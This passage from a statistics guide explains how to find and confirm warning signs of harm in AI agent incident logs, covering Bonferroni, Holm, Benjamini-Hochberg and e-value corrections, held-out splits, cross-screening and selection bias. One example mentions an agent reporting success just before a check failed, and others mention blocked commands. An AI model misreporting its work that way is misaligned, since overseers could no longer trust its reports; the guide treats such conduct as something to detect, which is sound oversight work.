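When testing extra signals has a downside, a forecast can help decide which to drop. Bekerman and colleagues use the first part of the data to predict each outcome's test result in the second, and carry forward only those with a reasonable chance of passing. Their version also allows for hidden bias, but the idea works without that. For example, a signal seen in exactly 10 discovery harms would have about a 20% chance of appearing in at least 13 held-out harms if its true share were 10%. If the list is too long, signals with such a low chance should be dropped first.

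### Four corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. Three other methods are common, and they differ in what they guarantee and in which kinds of dependence between tests they allow.

Suppose the nine most common of the 20 signals appear in 19, 17, 16, 14, 14, 13, 12, 10 and 9 of the held-out harms, and the other eleven in 8 or fewer. These counts are roughly what the example would produce. The sixth-smallest p-value is 0.0015, for the signal that appears in 13 harms. The seventh is 0.0043 (12 harms) and the eighth is 0.028 (10 harms). In the table, $m$ is the number of tests, $p_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest p-value, and $q$ is the false discovery rate the analyst will accept, here also 5%.

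| Method | Rule | Guarantee | Dependence allowed | Signals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Accept every $p \le \alpha/m$ | Family-wise error rate at most $\alpha$ | Any | 6 |
| Holm | Accept $p_{(1)}, p_{(2)}, \dots$ while $p_{(i)} \le \alpha/(m-i+1)$; stop at the first failure | Family-wise error rate at most $\alpha$ | Any | 6 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest $i$ with $p_{(i)} \le iq/m$; accept the $i$ smallest | False discovery rate at most $q$ | Independence or a form of positive dependence | 7 |
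| Benjamini-Yekutieli | The same, with $q$ divided by $1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m$ | False discovery rate at most $q$ | Any | 7 |

Holm's method never accepts fewer signals than Bonferroni's and gives the same guarantee. If $m_0$ of the $m$ signals are unrelated to harm, the method can accept at most $m - m_0$ signals, all of them real, before it first accepts an unrelated one. That unrelated signal's p-value must therefore be at most $\alpha/m_0$. By the Bonferroni argument, the chance that any of the $m_0$ unrelated signals has a p-value that small is at most $\alpha$. In the example, Holm's method would accept a signal with 12 harms only after nine others had passed, so it has no advantage over Bonferroni's there.

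The Benjamini-Hochberg method passes a seventh signal because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the expected share of false signals on the list, so each strong signal that passes allows slightly more error among the weaker ones. The limit applies to the list as a whole, so an analyst can't claim that the weakest signal on it has only a 5% chance of being false.

The choice of guarantee depends on how much harm a false confirmation would do. If every confirmed signal leads to blocked sessions and angry customers, the family-wise rate is the better choice. If a confirmed signal only adds some sessions to a reviewer's queue, one false signal among 20 does little harm.

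The positive dependence that Benjamini-Hochberg allows means, roughly, that a high p-value for a signal unrelated to the harm never makes low p-values more likely for the others. Overlapping signals, such as having credentials and having write access, usually meet this condition, but mutually exclusive signals don't. For example, if every session runs either model A or model B and A happens to be overrepresented among the harms, B must be underrepresented. In practice the method tolerates many kinds of dependence, and Heller, Bogomolov and Benjamini (2013), in *Deciding whether follow-up studies have replicated findings*, found that a related procedure controlled its error rate in simulations with realistic genetic data. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on this can use Benjamini-Yekutieli, which divides $q$ by about 3.6 for 20 tests and 6.6 for 400.

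A newer option replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the signal is unrelated to harm, so a large one is evidence that the signal is related to harm. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses e-values to look for patterns in the behavior of AI models. It converts each p-value to an e-value with the formula $e = \kappa p^{\kappa - 1}$, where the analyst fixes $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 beforehand. The e-BH procedure then finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th largest e-value is at least $m/(iq)$, where $m$ is the number of signals tested and $q$ is the target false discovery rate, and accepts the signals with the $i$ largest e-values. This controls the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another.

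With $\kappa = 0.1$, the basic version of e-BH accepts only five of the 20 signals, two fewer than Benjamini-Yekutieli, so it is not very useful for a single held-out test. It is more useful when data arrive in batches, because the analyst can multiply a signal's e-values from successive batches and still have a valid e-value, which is not generally true of p-values.

### Signals too rare to pass

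Some tests can't produce a significant result, whatever the data. *Significant Subgraph Mining with Multiple Testing Correction* (2014) explains the statistician Tarone's observation that such tests don't need to count towards the correction for multiple testing.

This matters most when the analyst searches for combinations of signals. There are 10.6 million ways to choose three of 400 signals, which puts the Bonferroni level at about 0.000000005. But most triples are very rare. If each signal appears in 5% of sessions, independently of the others, a given triple will appear in an average of about 1.3 sessions out of 10,100 (100 harms and 10,000 comparison sessions).

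Fisher's exact test, a standard test for such tables, takes the number of sessions with the triple as fixed and asks how likely it is that so many of them would be harms by chance. If three sessions show the triple, the strongest possible result is that all three are harms, which has a probability of

$$\frac{100}{10{,}100} \times \frac{99}{10{,}099} \times \frac{98}{10{,}098} \approx 0.0000009.$$

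A triple seen in three sessions therefore cannot pass at any level below that. Only about 4% of the triples, or 417,000, appear in four or more sessions, so the analyst can divide 0.05 by 417,000 instead of 10.6 million. The resulting level, 0.00000012, is low enough that no triple seen in three or fewer sessions could pass, which justifies leaving those triples out of the count.

The argument is the same as for dropped signals. A test that can't pass adds nothing to the sum in the proof. The analyst must decide whether to exclude each triple based on its total number of appearances, without checking how many of those were in harms. *Searching for significant patterns in stratified data* (2015) extends the method to tests that compare sessions within categories, which could be customers or tasks.

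Tarone's observation doesn't change the correction for the 400 single signals, because each appears in about 500 of the 10,100 sessions, often enough that all of them could reach significance.

### Overlapping signals

Bonferroni's correction is valid for overlapping signals but stricter than necessary. If the 20 signals carried forward consist of four groups of five, and the signals in each group nearly always occur together, the analyst is effectively running about four tests rather than 20.

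A permutation test can take this into account. The computer shuffles whole episodes as before, but after each shuffle it counts how many harms show each of the 20 signals and records only the highest count. The threshold is the lowest count that this maximum reaches in at most 5% of shuffles. If some signals are more common than others, the computer records the smallest p-value instead.

With 20 independent signals, the threshold would be 13 harms, the same as with Bonferroni. If the signals formed four groups of near-duplicates, the threshold would be 11, and the power for each real signal would rise from 62% to 82%. The analyst could get the same threshold by choosing one signal from each group before opening the held-out part, which is simpler but only works well if the groups are obvious.

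Shuffling can even account for a search through an unknown number of patterns. *Multiple Hypothesis Testing in Pattern Discovery* (2009) runs a data-mining program on randomized copies of the data and uses the results to calculate valid p-values for the patterns found in the real data. But this only works if a computer can repeat the whole search.

### Candidates invented while reading the data

Many good ideas for warning signs come from people who read transcripts. Suppose an engineer reads 50 harmful sessions in the discovery part and notices that the agent often reported success just before a check failed. A Bonferroni correction would require dividing by the number of patterns the engineer could have noticed if the sessions had contained them, and nobody knows that number. Nobody can repeat the engineer's reading on shuffled data either.

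The held-out test still works because the proof above depends on the number of signals tested, not on how the analyst found them or how many others the analyst considered. No other method offers comparable protection for candidates of this kind.

Language models can now produce such candidates in bulk, but many untested candidates are wrong. Madras and colleagues examined five methods in which a language model investigates another model and reports patterns in its behavior, such as an image generator drawing mostly right-handed people. None of the methods used a statistical test. When the researchers checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries, they estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the patterns were false, depending on the method. They then reserved half of the queries for testing the reported patterns with e-BH. This lowered the false discovery rate to around the 10% target,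 but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns on average for the same number of queries.

The best-documented method for text data is probably HypotheSAEs, from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. It works in three steps:

1. A program converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each text with only a few active features, learns about a thousand features from these lists.
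2. A regression selects the features that best predict the outcome, such as whether readers clicked on a headline.
3. A language model reads texts in which a selected feature is strongly or weakly active and describes the difference in words, for example "asks a question directly to the reader".

The researchers generated 20 candidates for each of three datasets (news headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress) and tested them on held-out texts at a significance level of 0.05/20, as in the worked example. Of the 60 candidates, 45 passed. With three other methods, 24, 23 and 20 passed. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 candidates were significant. A candidate that predicted the outcome could still fail, because the test measured whether it added predictive power beyond the other candidates.

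These success rates won't carry over to incident logs. The held-out sets contained 4,400 to 12,000 texts with common outcomes, whereas the log has 100 held-out harms.

HypotheSAEs selects features inside the network, but what people will use is the description in words, and the two may not match. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much can be lost. They measure a feature by its separation, the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without it. If $Z$ is the feature and $\hat Z$ the description, then

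$$S(\hat Z) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall}, \text{precision})}{\min(P(\hat Z = 0), P(Z = 0))}.$$

Recall is the share of texts with the feature that also fit the description, and precision is the share of texts fitting the description that also have the feature. In a table with one comparison session per harm, a real signal from the example has a separation of about 0.26. The bound then guarantees that the description has a positive separation only if recall and precision both exceed about 77%. The analyst should therefore run the held-out test on the written description rather than the feature that suggested it.

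A held-out test can also reject every candidate, which is a good sign for the method. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe how another model's answers change after further training or editing. A second language model then tried to use each description to tell the two versions' answers apart on held-out prompts, without knowing which version had written them. With the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, an average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed for a model trained on long chains of reasoning. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 passed on the same set of prompts, although about 10 of 50 did on another set.

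Pope and colleagues also found that their descriptions tended to combine several differences, since a broader description makes the two versions easier to tell apart. A warning sign such as "the user is terse, repeats instructions and mentions a deadline" also combines several signals, so it could pass because of the repeated instructions alone, and the operator would then watch for deadlines unnecessarily. Splitting it into three signals before the test adds two tests, which wouldn't change the threshold in the example.

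A model can also propose a signal that merely restates the outcome. One of the rival methods that Movva and colleagues tested predicted restaurant ratings from whether the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". An equivalent signal in an incident log would be a user asking where the files went. Cutting transcripts before the harm, as described earlier, removes most such candidates.

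An automated search also needs a technical barrier around the held-out data, because code written by a language model may load every file it can find. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) proposes a system in which the generated code receives only the exploration data and can't reach the validation file.

### What counts as replication

The two-stage procedure accepts a signal if it is significant in the held-out part after correcting for the number of signals carried forward. Heller and colleagues argue for a stricter standard before calling a finding replicated. They count a finding based on the follow-up study alone as a discovery of that study, and they require evidence that the effect exists in both studies to call it replicated.

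Whether a signal must be significant in both parts of the log depends on how the analyst divided it. After a random split, a signal is a precursor either in both halves or in neither, so significance in the held-out half is enough. If the held-out part comes from a later period or another operator, a signal could be a precursor in only one part. An operator that only needs to know whether the signal works on its newer agents can still rely on the held-out part, but showing that the signal worked both before and after an upgrade requires evidence from both parts.

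For a single signal, such a claim requires a p-value of at most 0.05 in each part. For many signals, the simplest valid method is to divide the 5% error rate between the parts, then correct the discovery test for all 400 candidates and the held-out test for the 20 carried forward. In the example, a signal then needs 16 harms in the discovery part and 14 in the held-out part.

Heller and colleagues propose a less strict measure, the r-value. A signal's r-value is the lowest false discovery rate at which it would count as replicated. To find the signals with r-values of at most $q$, the analyst looks for the largest number $s$ such that at least $s$ signals satisfy both

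$$p_1 \le \frac{s\,c_1 q}{400} \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_2 \le \frac{s\,c_2 q}{20},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the p-values in the discovery and held-out parts. The constant $c_2$ sets the emphasis on the second part, and the researchers recommend 0.5. The constant $c_1$ depends on a cautious guess at the share of candidates with no effect in either part. For genetic searches they suggest 80%, which gives a $c_1$ of about 2.3 when $q$ is 5%.

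The table compares the criteria. Its first row simply requires an uncorrected p-value below 0.05 in both parts.

| Criterion | Discovery harms needed | Held-out harms needed | Real signals accepted, of 10 | Unrelated signals accepted, of 390 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected in both parts | 10 | 10 | 7.9 | 0.3 |
| Corrected in the held-out part | 10 | 13 | 5.5 | 0.02 |
| r-value of at most 0.05 | 13 to 15 | 11 to 14 | 3.8 | under 0.01 |
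| Corrected in both parts | 16 | 14 | 1.4 | under 0.01 |

The uncorrected rule works better here than its reputation suggests. It accepts at least one unrelated signal in about a quarter of logs, but on average only about 4% of the signals it accepts are unrelated. These rates depend on the number of candidates, which the analyst usually doesn't know. With 4,000 candidates and the same ten real signals, the rule would accept about three unrelated ones.

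The r-value reduces power in this example because 100 harms are too few for strong evidence in the discovery part. Genetic studies often have thousands of cases. In a search for variants linked to Crohn's disease, researchers screened 635,547 variants and followed up 126. A Bonferroni correction on the follow-up alone confirmed 30. Heller and colleagues found that 52, including those 30, had r-values of at most 0.05. Much of the gain comes from controlling the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate.

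### What a failed confirmation means

In the example, a real signal has a 55% chance of passing both the screen and the held-out test. The chance that all ten real signals pass both is about one in 400, so some will almost certainly fail.

A real signal that reaches the held-out test fails it 38% of the time, and an unrelated one almost always fails, so failing reduces the odds that a signal is real by a factor of only about 2.6. Of the 20 signals carried forward, about 14.4 fail, and 3.4 of those are real. A signal that passed the screen but failed confirmation therefore has a 24% chance of being real, compared with 2.5% for a candidate picked at random from the original 400.

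A failed confirmation is stronger evidence against a signal when the test is large enough to detect a real effect. About half of phase III trials, the large final tests of a drug, fail despite a promising earlier trial. Heller and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect was absent, because they consider those trials large enough to have detected it. With 200 held-out harms instead of 100, the power in the example would be about 92%, and a failure would divide the odds that the signal is real by more than ten.

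The number of held-out harms that show a signal is more informative than whether the signal passes or fails the held-out test. For a signal that either triples the risk of harm or is unrelated to it, each additional held-out harm that shows the signal triples the odds that the signal is real. The table starts from the 8.9 real and 11 unrelated signals that pass the screen.

| Held-out harms with the signal | Result | Chance that the signal is real |
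|---|---|---|
| 12 | Fails | 97% |
| 10 | Fails | 78% |
| 9 | Fails | 54% |
| 8 | Fails | 28% |
| 5 | Fails | 1.4% |

An analyst couldn't calculate these percentages for a real log, because they depend on knowing that ten of the 400 signals triple the risk. But in general, a signal that falls one harm short of the threshold has gained support from the held-out part, while one that appears at its ordinary rate of 5% has lost nearly all its support.

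The analyst should report the count for every signal tested and describe those that fail as unconfirmed, not refuted. Lowering the threshold to 12 after seeing the results would break the guarantee for the whole list. The analyst can include a signal that narrowly missed the threshold in the next test, on harms that occur after the held-out data was opened, counting it among the signals carried forward.

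## When splitting is worth its cost in power

With half the log held out, the analyst confirms about 5.5 of the ten real signals. Testing all 400 signals on the whole log would find more of the real ones, even after a Bonferroni correction for all 400 tests. Splitting is therefore worthwhile only if it has a benefit that makes up for the missed signals, which depends mostly on where the candidate signals came from.

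### Three analyses of the same log

The table compares three ways to use the 200 harms, which are again independent. Each way keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%.

| Analysis | Harms that must show the signal | Real signals found, of 10 | Unrelated signals found, of 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test all 400 on the whole log | 24 of 200 | 7.8 | 0.03 |
| Screen on half, then test both halves together | 10 of the first 100, and 24 of all 200 | 7.5 | 0.02 |
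| Screen on half, confirm on the other half | 10 of the first 100, and 13 of the other 100 | 5.5 | 0.02 |

Dividing 5% by 400 gives a cutoff of 0.000125. An unrelated signal appears in 23 or more harms with probability 0.00019 and in 24 or more with probability 0.00007, so the threshold is 24.

To pass the held-out test, a signal must appear in at least 10 harms in the discovery part and 13 in the held-out part, or 23 in total, so splitting finds almost nothing that the test on the whole log would miss. Splitting also rejects many signals whose harms fall unevenly between the halves. A typical real signal, seen in 27 harms, passes in only about 61% of random splits. For example, if 17 of its harms land in the discovery part, the other 10 are too few to confirm it.

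The loss is proportionally greater for weaker signals. If each of the ten real signals only doubled the risk, testing on the whole log would find 1.4 of them on average, and splitting the log would find about 0.75.

However, the first two analyses are valid only if someone fixed the list of 400 signals before anyone looked at the harms. Suppose the 400 are the most promising of 4,000 ideas that engineers tried on the log. The correction should then cover all 4,000 tests, because if it covers only 400, the chance of at least one false positive is about 25%. The held-out test keeps that chance at or below 5% in either case. The first two analyses also use every harm, so they leave no data for a separate replication.

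Splitting the log can still find more real signals if people have to read transcripts to think of them. If a list of 400 candidates written before anyone reads the transcripts contains only seven of the ten real signals, testing it on the whole log would find about 5.5 of them on average. Splitting would find as many if reading the discovery part revealed the other three, and more if the original list contained fewer than seven and reading revealed all the missing ones.

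### Cox's calculation

The statistician David Cox worked out the cost of splitting in 1975 for a simple case, which Vovk (2020), in *A note on data splitting with e-values*, restates. There are $m$ groups of measurements, and only one has a mean above zero. The researcher uses a share $s$ of the data to pick the group with the highest average, then tests that group on the rest. The probability of picking the right group and getting a significant result is

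$$\int \Phi(v)^{m-1}\,\varphi\!\left(v-\Delta\sqrt{s}\right)dv \;\times\; \Phi\!\left(\Delta\sqrt{1-s}-k_\alpha\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true mean divided by its standard error in the full data, $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the distribution and density functions of the standard normal distribution, and $k_\alpha$ is the critical value of the test. The integral is the chance of picking the right group, which grows with $s$. The other factor is the chance that the test succeeds, which shrinks as $s$ grows. The table gives some of Cox's results for a test at the 1% level. The last column gives results for a test of the highest average in the full data, corrected for the number of groups.

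| Groups | $\Delta$ | 20% used to select | 40% | 60% | No split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 75% | 57% | 92% |
| 10 | 4 | 54% | 64% | 53% | 82% |
| 10 | 6 | 85% | 96% | 93% | 99.8% |

With two groups, it works best to use the smallest share of the data for selection, but with ten, 40% is better because picking the right group takes more data. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80%, which Vovk calls "quite high". In the worked example, splitting the log finds 71% as many real signals as testing on the whole log.

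### Joint analysis

Geneticists faced the same choice when measuring hundreds of thousands of genetic markers in thousands of people was very expensive. In the first stage, they measured all the markers in some of the people. In the second, they measured only the promising markers in the rest. The standard analysis treated the second stage as a replication and tested for significance in that stage alone. Skol and colleagues (2006) showed in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* that analyzing both stages together almost always gives more power, even though it requires a stricter significance level. This held even when the effect size differed between the stages. They recommended joint analysis especially when at least 30% of the people are in the first stage and at least 1% of the markers go on to the second. The worked example meets both conditions, with 50%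 of the harms in the first stage and 5% of the signals going on to the second.

Joint analysis is more powerful because it uses the strength of the first result as well as whether it passed the screen. A signal seen in 18 discovery harms needs only six more to reach 24, whereas every signal needs 13 in the held-out test.

If joint analysis finds slightly fewer signals than testing everything on the whole log, the reason to use it is cost. When people or a language model must read transcripts to detect each signal, the analyst pays to check 400 signals in one half of the data and about 20 in the other. This is 53% of the full cost, and it loses only 0.3 real signals. Thomas, Casey and colleagues (2009), in *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies*, report similar savings of about 50% in genetics. They also note that as prices fell, many researchers were abandoning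 the two-stage design and measuring everything in everyone. Cheap labelling by language models could make screening unnecessary for incident logs too.

Thomas and colleagues object to treating the second stage as a replication. In their view, the two-stage design is an efficient way to discover associations, which must still be replicated in a truly independent study of a similar population. The objection applies equally to a random held-out half. With a list fixed in advance, a random split loses about two real signals, and the resulting test still isn't independent in their sense. Holding out a later period or another operator's log loses about as much power but gives a test that is closer to independent.

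An analyst can also keep the discovery data by correcting for the screen directly. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (McGough, Witten and Kessler, 2026) does this for researchers who examine individual coefficients only if an overall test of the regression is significant. It calculates each p-value among the datasets that would have passed the overall test, and shows that this retains more information than splitting in many of the settings it considers. The same idea works in the example, where 0.23% of the unrelated signals that pass the screen appear in at least 24 of the 200 harms. This is just under the 0.25% allowed for 20 tests, so the threshold is again 24, and the analyst finds 7.5 real signals. But the calculation needs an exact screening rule, such as "at least 10 of 100 harms", and assumes that the signals are independent.

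### Combining a fixed list with a split

Many analysts start with a few suspected signals and hope to find many more. *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries* (Anderson and Magruder, 2017) proposes a hybrid approach. Researchers name the most likely or most important hypotheses before seeing any data and test them on the full sample. They look for other hypotheses in one part of the data, test those on the rest, and correct for multiple testing across both groups of hypotheses.

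Suppose the analyst names 20 signals in advance, four of them real, and allots half of the 5% error rate to them. Each named signal then has to appear in at least 21 of the 200 harms. The analyst screens the other 380 signals as usual on half of the harms, and about 16 reach the test on the held-out half, where the threshold is still 13 of 100. On average this finds 3.7 of the four real signals that were named and 3.3 of the six that were not, or 7.0 in total. The analyst has to wait until the list from the screen is final before testing the named signals, because that test uses all 200 harms and would reveal something about the held-out half.

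Anderson and Magruder are often cited for a figure of 90%, but it belongs to an improved version of the plain split, not to the hybrid. That version made about 90% as many discoveries as a pre-analysis plan that included every hypothesis. This result has several conditions:

- The hypotheses are equally plausible and equally interesting.
- The researcher explores only about 15% of the data.
- Nearly every hypothesis goes on to the confirmation test (any with a t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, above 0.2).
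- The confirmation tests are one-sided, in the direction that the exploration suggested.

An equal split with a conventional screen did much worse. With 20 hypotheses and an expected t-statistic of 2.5, the full plan had 2.2 times the power of this split. That t-statistic is close to the median for the main results of 61 published field experiments. One-sided tests alone raised the power of the split by 34%, but an analyst looking for warning signs can't get that gain, because the search is one-sided from the start.

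Fafchamps and Labonne had found that an equal split was better than the alternatives they tried. This is compatible with Anderson and Magruder's result because Fafchamps and Labonne varied either the share or the screen, while Anderson and Magruder made the explored share smaller and the screen more lenient at the same time.

### How much to hold out

The next table varies the explored share in the worked example. The analyst ranks the 400 signals by how many discovery harms show them, then tests a list of the top ones on the held-out harms alone. The fourth column uses the list length that confirms the most real signals, and the last column limits the list to 20 signals.

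| Share explored | Harms explored / held out | Best list length | Real signals confirmed | Confirmed with a list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 200 | 400 | 7.8 | |
| 15% | 30 / 170 | 382 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 50 / 150 | 92 | 6.8 | 5.5 |
| 35% | 70 / 130 | 61 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 50% | 100 / 100 | 34 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 150 / 50 | 15 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

If the list can be any length, less exploration is always better, and none is best. At 15%, the screen drops only 18 of the 400 signals, so exploration achieves almost nothing.

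Each signal carried forward may need a written definition and someone to look for it in the held-out transcripts, so the analyst may be able to test only 20. The discovery part then needs enough harms to rank the real signals near the top, and about a third of the data works best. For the split portion of their hybrid, Anderson and Magruder recommend, based on simulations, exploring 35% of the data and carrying forward hypotheses with a t-statistic above about 1.6. The exact share matters little, since any share from a quarter to a half confirms at least 5.5 real signals in the example.

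The analyst can also use the explored part to set a different threshold for each signal. Rubin, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *A Method to Increase the Power of Multiple Testing Procedures*, estimate each effect on one part of the data and use the estimates to choose the thresholds for the other part. They find that this sometimes greatly outperforms a common threshold, particularly when the analyst can pool estimates across tests. If the effects are all equal, a common threshold is best. Anderson and Magruder tried a similar refinement and gained less than 2% in power over a lenient screen, so separate thresholds are probably not worth the trouble for a log with few harms.

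### Using both halves twice

Cross-screening gives each half both roles. Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, describe the steps:

1. Split the data into random halves, A and B.
2. Use A to choose signals, and test them on B with an error rate of 2.5%.
3. Use B to choose signals, and test them on A with an error rate of 2.5%.
4. Accept every signal that passes in either direction.

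Each direction has at most a 2.5% chance of a false positive, so the total is at most 5%. In the example, the stricter error rate raises the held-out threshold from 13 to 14 harms, but each signal can pass in either direction. Cross-screening finds about 6.4 real signals, compared with 5.5 for a single split. About 2.5 of the 6.4 pass in both directions.

The method adds the condition that the choice made from B must not depend on A, which is hard to meet when people choose the signals. An engineer who has read the transcripts in A can't also choose signals from B. Zhao and colleagues recommend a fixed algorithm for both choices, though using two people who don't communicate would also work. The units must also be independent, so no episode can be split between A and B, and the method doesn't apply to a single time series. It also leaves no data unseen.

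Zhao and colleagues warn that cross-screening performs poorly with ten or fewer hypotheses when hidden bias is not a concern. It helps most in analyses that allow for such bias, which a later section covers. Zhao and colleagues also suggest ranking the chosen signals and testing them in order, each at the full error rate, until one fails. This removes the correction for multiple tests, but if a real signal fails by chance, the signals ranked below it are never tested. On the example's held-out half, testing in order after a single split would confirm at most 5.6 of the ten real signals on average, even if all ten were ranked first.

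### Repeating the split many times

Two analysts who split the same log at random can reach different conclusions, as in the example of the signal seen in 27 harms. Cox considered this an obvious disadvantage of random splitting. Vovk split each simulated dataset 100 times and found that the significance of the result often depended strongly on the split.

One remedy is to repeat the whole procedure over many splits, take the median of each signal's corrected p-values, and double it. The doubling is necessary because the splits reuse the same data. The result then hardly depends on how the data happen to be split, but the analyst finds fewer signals than with one split. In the example, a signal has to appear in about 28 of the 200 harms to pass, and fewer than five of the ten real signals appear that often.

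Vovk proposes e-values instead, because the average of several e-values is a valid e-value without correction. With either method, a computer must repeat the selection from scratch for every split, which rules out signals that people find by reading.

### Thinning counts

Sometimes the analyst can't hold out whole units. Suppose an operator records how often each customer's agents attempted various blocked commands, and the analyst wants to group customers by those counts and then test which commands differ between the groups. A held-out customer would have no group, so the analyst couldn't include that customer in the test. Geneticists have the same problem when they sort cells into types by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the types.

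Thinning divides each count instead. For every event in a customer's count, the computer tosses a coin to decide which of two parts receives it, so each customer appears in both parts. If the original count follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a steady rate, the two parts are independent. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2022) points out that this is true only for Poisson counts. In general, if each event goes to the first part with probability $\varepsilon$, then

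$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(X) - E(X)\bigr].$$

The covariance between the two parts is zero when the count's variance equals its mean, as it does for a Poisson count. When harms come in episodes, the variance is larger than the mean. For example, an unrelated signal that marks all or none of the five harms in each of 40 episodes, with a mean count of 10, has a variance of 47.5. After an equal thinning, the two parts have a correlation of 0.65. For a log with one record per harm, thinning is the same as splitting individual harms at random, and it fails when harms from the same episode fall into both parts.

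Negative binomial counts vary more than Poisson counts, so a variant of splitting for them adds extra randomness to the division, in an amount that has to match the excess variance. According to *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023), too little randomness leaves the parts positively correlated, and too much makes them negatively correlated. *Negative binomial count splitting for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2023) shows that the correlation gets stronger as the error in the assumed excess variance grows.

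That excess is hard to estimate. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (2024) used a single estimate for simulated groups that differed in their excess variance, and the tests produced too many false positives. The review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) also cautions that using an estimated excess doesn't guarantee that the parts are independent. With only a few dozen episodes, the estimate would be very rough, so thinning is a poor choice for harms. It is more suitable for common events such as blocked commands, where there may be plenty of separate data for estimating the excess. Thinning also adds no information, since it only divides the original evidence between the parts.

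### The example with 40 harms

The power lost by splitting depends heavily on the number of harms. With 400 harms, an equal split would confirm about 9.2 of the ten real signals, while a test on the whole log would find nearly all of them. Losing less than one signal is a reasonable trade for being able to explore freely.

With 40 harms, neither method works. Testing all 400 signals requires a signal to appear in 10 of the 40 harms, and on average only 0.4 of the ten real signals do. Splitting the data equally also confirms about 0.4 real signals on average. Changing the relative sizes of the parts doesn't raise that average to one.

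The number of candidates now matters much more. The table assumes the analyst tests a fixed list of candidates on all the harms with a Bonferroni correction, and it shows the chance of detecting a signal that triples the risk.

| Signals on the list | 200 harms | 100 harms | 40 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 89% | 65% |
| 3 | 98% | 82% | 47% |
| 14 | 95% | 62% | 30% |
| 70 | 89% | 50% | 17% |
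| 400 | 78% | 29% | 4% |

Testing 400 signals instead of one reduces power by about a fifth when there are 200 harms, and almost to zero when there are 40. If experts choose three signals and two are real, the analyst finds 0.9 real signals on average, more than twice as many as by testing all 400.

### Choosing a design

The analyst should choose the design before looking at the harms, using the expected number of independent episodes and the smallest risk ratio that would change what the operator does.

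- **The list is complete and fixed in advance.** Test every signal on the whole log and correct for the full list. If labelling is expensive, screen on part of the log and analyze both parts jointly. Later harms or another log can then provide a replication.
- **Some signals are on a list and others will come from reading transcripts.** Use the hybrid. Test the listed signals on all the data, and explore about a third of the log to find the others.
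- **Most signals will come from reading transcripts.** Use a plain split, and explore between a third and a half of the log.
- **A computer makes the whole selection, and the list is long.** Cross-screening recovers some of the power that a single split loses, but a simple correction for the full list is usually better unless the analysis has to allow for hidden bias.
- **The operator needs to know whether a signal still works after a change of model, period or customer.** Hold out data from after the change, whatever the cost in power.

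If the best available design would confirm fewer than one real signal on average, the log can't support a screen. The analyst can still test one to three signals that someone had good reason to suspect beforehand. For all other candidates, the analyst can use the whole log for discovery and hold out harms that occur later for testing.

In the example with 40 harms, about 25 signals appear in at least five of them, and six or seven of those signals are real. Testing those 25 on another 100 harms would confirm about four of the real ones. If the first 40 harms took a year to accumulate, another 100 would take two and a half years, so the operator would do better to look for other companies willing to test the list on their own logs.

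## Estimating how strong a confirmed signal is

A signal that passes its held-out test is probably related to harm, but the operator also needs to know how strongly. The operator might take no action on a signal that raises the risk by half, but stop sessions over one that raises it fivefold. The estimate that first made the analyst notice a signal usually overstates its strength.

### Why selected estimates are too high

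In the two-stage procedure, a signal reaches the held-out test only if it appears in at least 10 of the 100 discovery harms. A signal seen in $x$ of 100 harms has an estimated risk ratio of $19x/(100-x)$. Any signal that passes the screen therefore has an estimate of at least $190/90$, or about 2.1, however weak it really is.

A signal with a true ratio of 1.5 appears in 7.3% of harms and passes the screen about 20% of the time. When it passes, it appears in an average of 11.2 discovery harms, which gives an estimated ratio of about 2.4. The analyst drops it in the other 80% of logs, which removes the low estimates that would balance the high ones. A signal with a true ratio of 3 passes 89% of the time, so it loses few of its low estimates, and its estimated ratio when it passes averages about 3.2.

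The table converts average counts into ratios. Its last two columns come from the held-out part.

| True ratio | Chance of passing the screen | Discovery estimate, if it passes | Held-out estimate, all signals carried forward | Held-out estimate, confirmed signals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 2.3 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 2.4 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 48% | 2.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 89% | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
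| 5 | 99.9% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The size of the bias depends mainly on power. Suppose an estimate $\hat\beta$ varies around the true value $\beta$ in a bell curve with standard error $s$, and the analyst keeps it only if it exceeds a threshold $t$. With $u = (t-\beta)/s$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ again the density and distribution functions of the standard normal distribution, the average excess is

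$$E(\hat\beta \mid \hat\beta > t) - \beta = s\,\frac{\varphi(u)}{1-\Phi(u)}.$$

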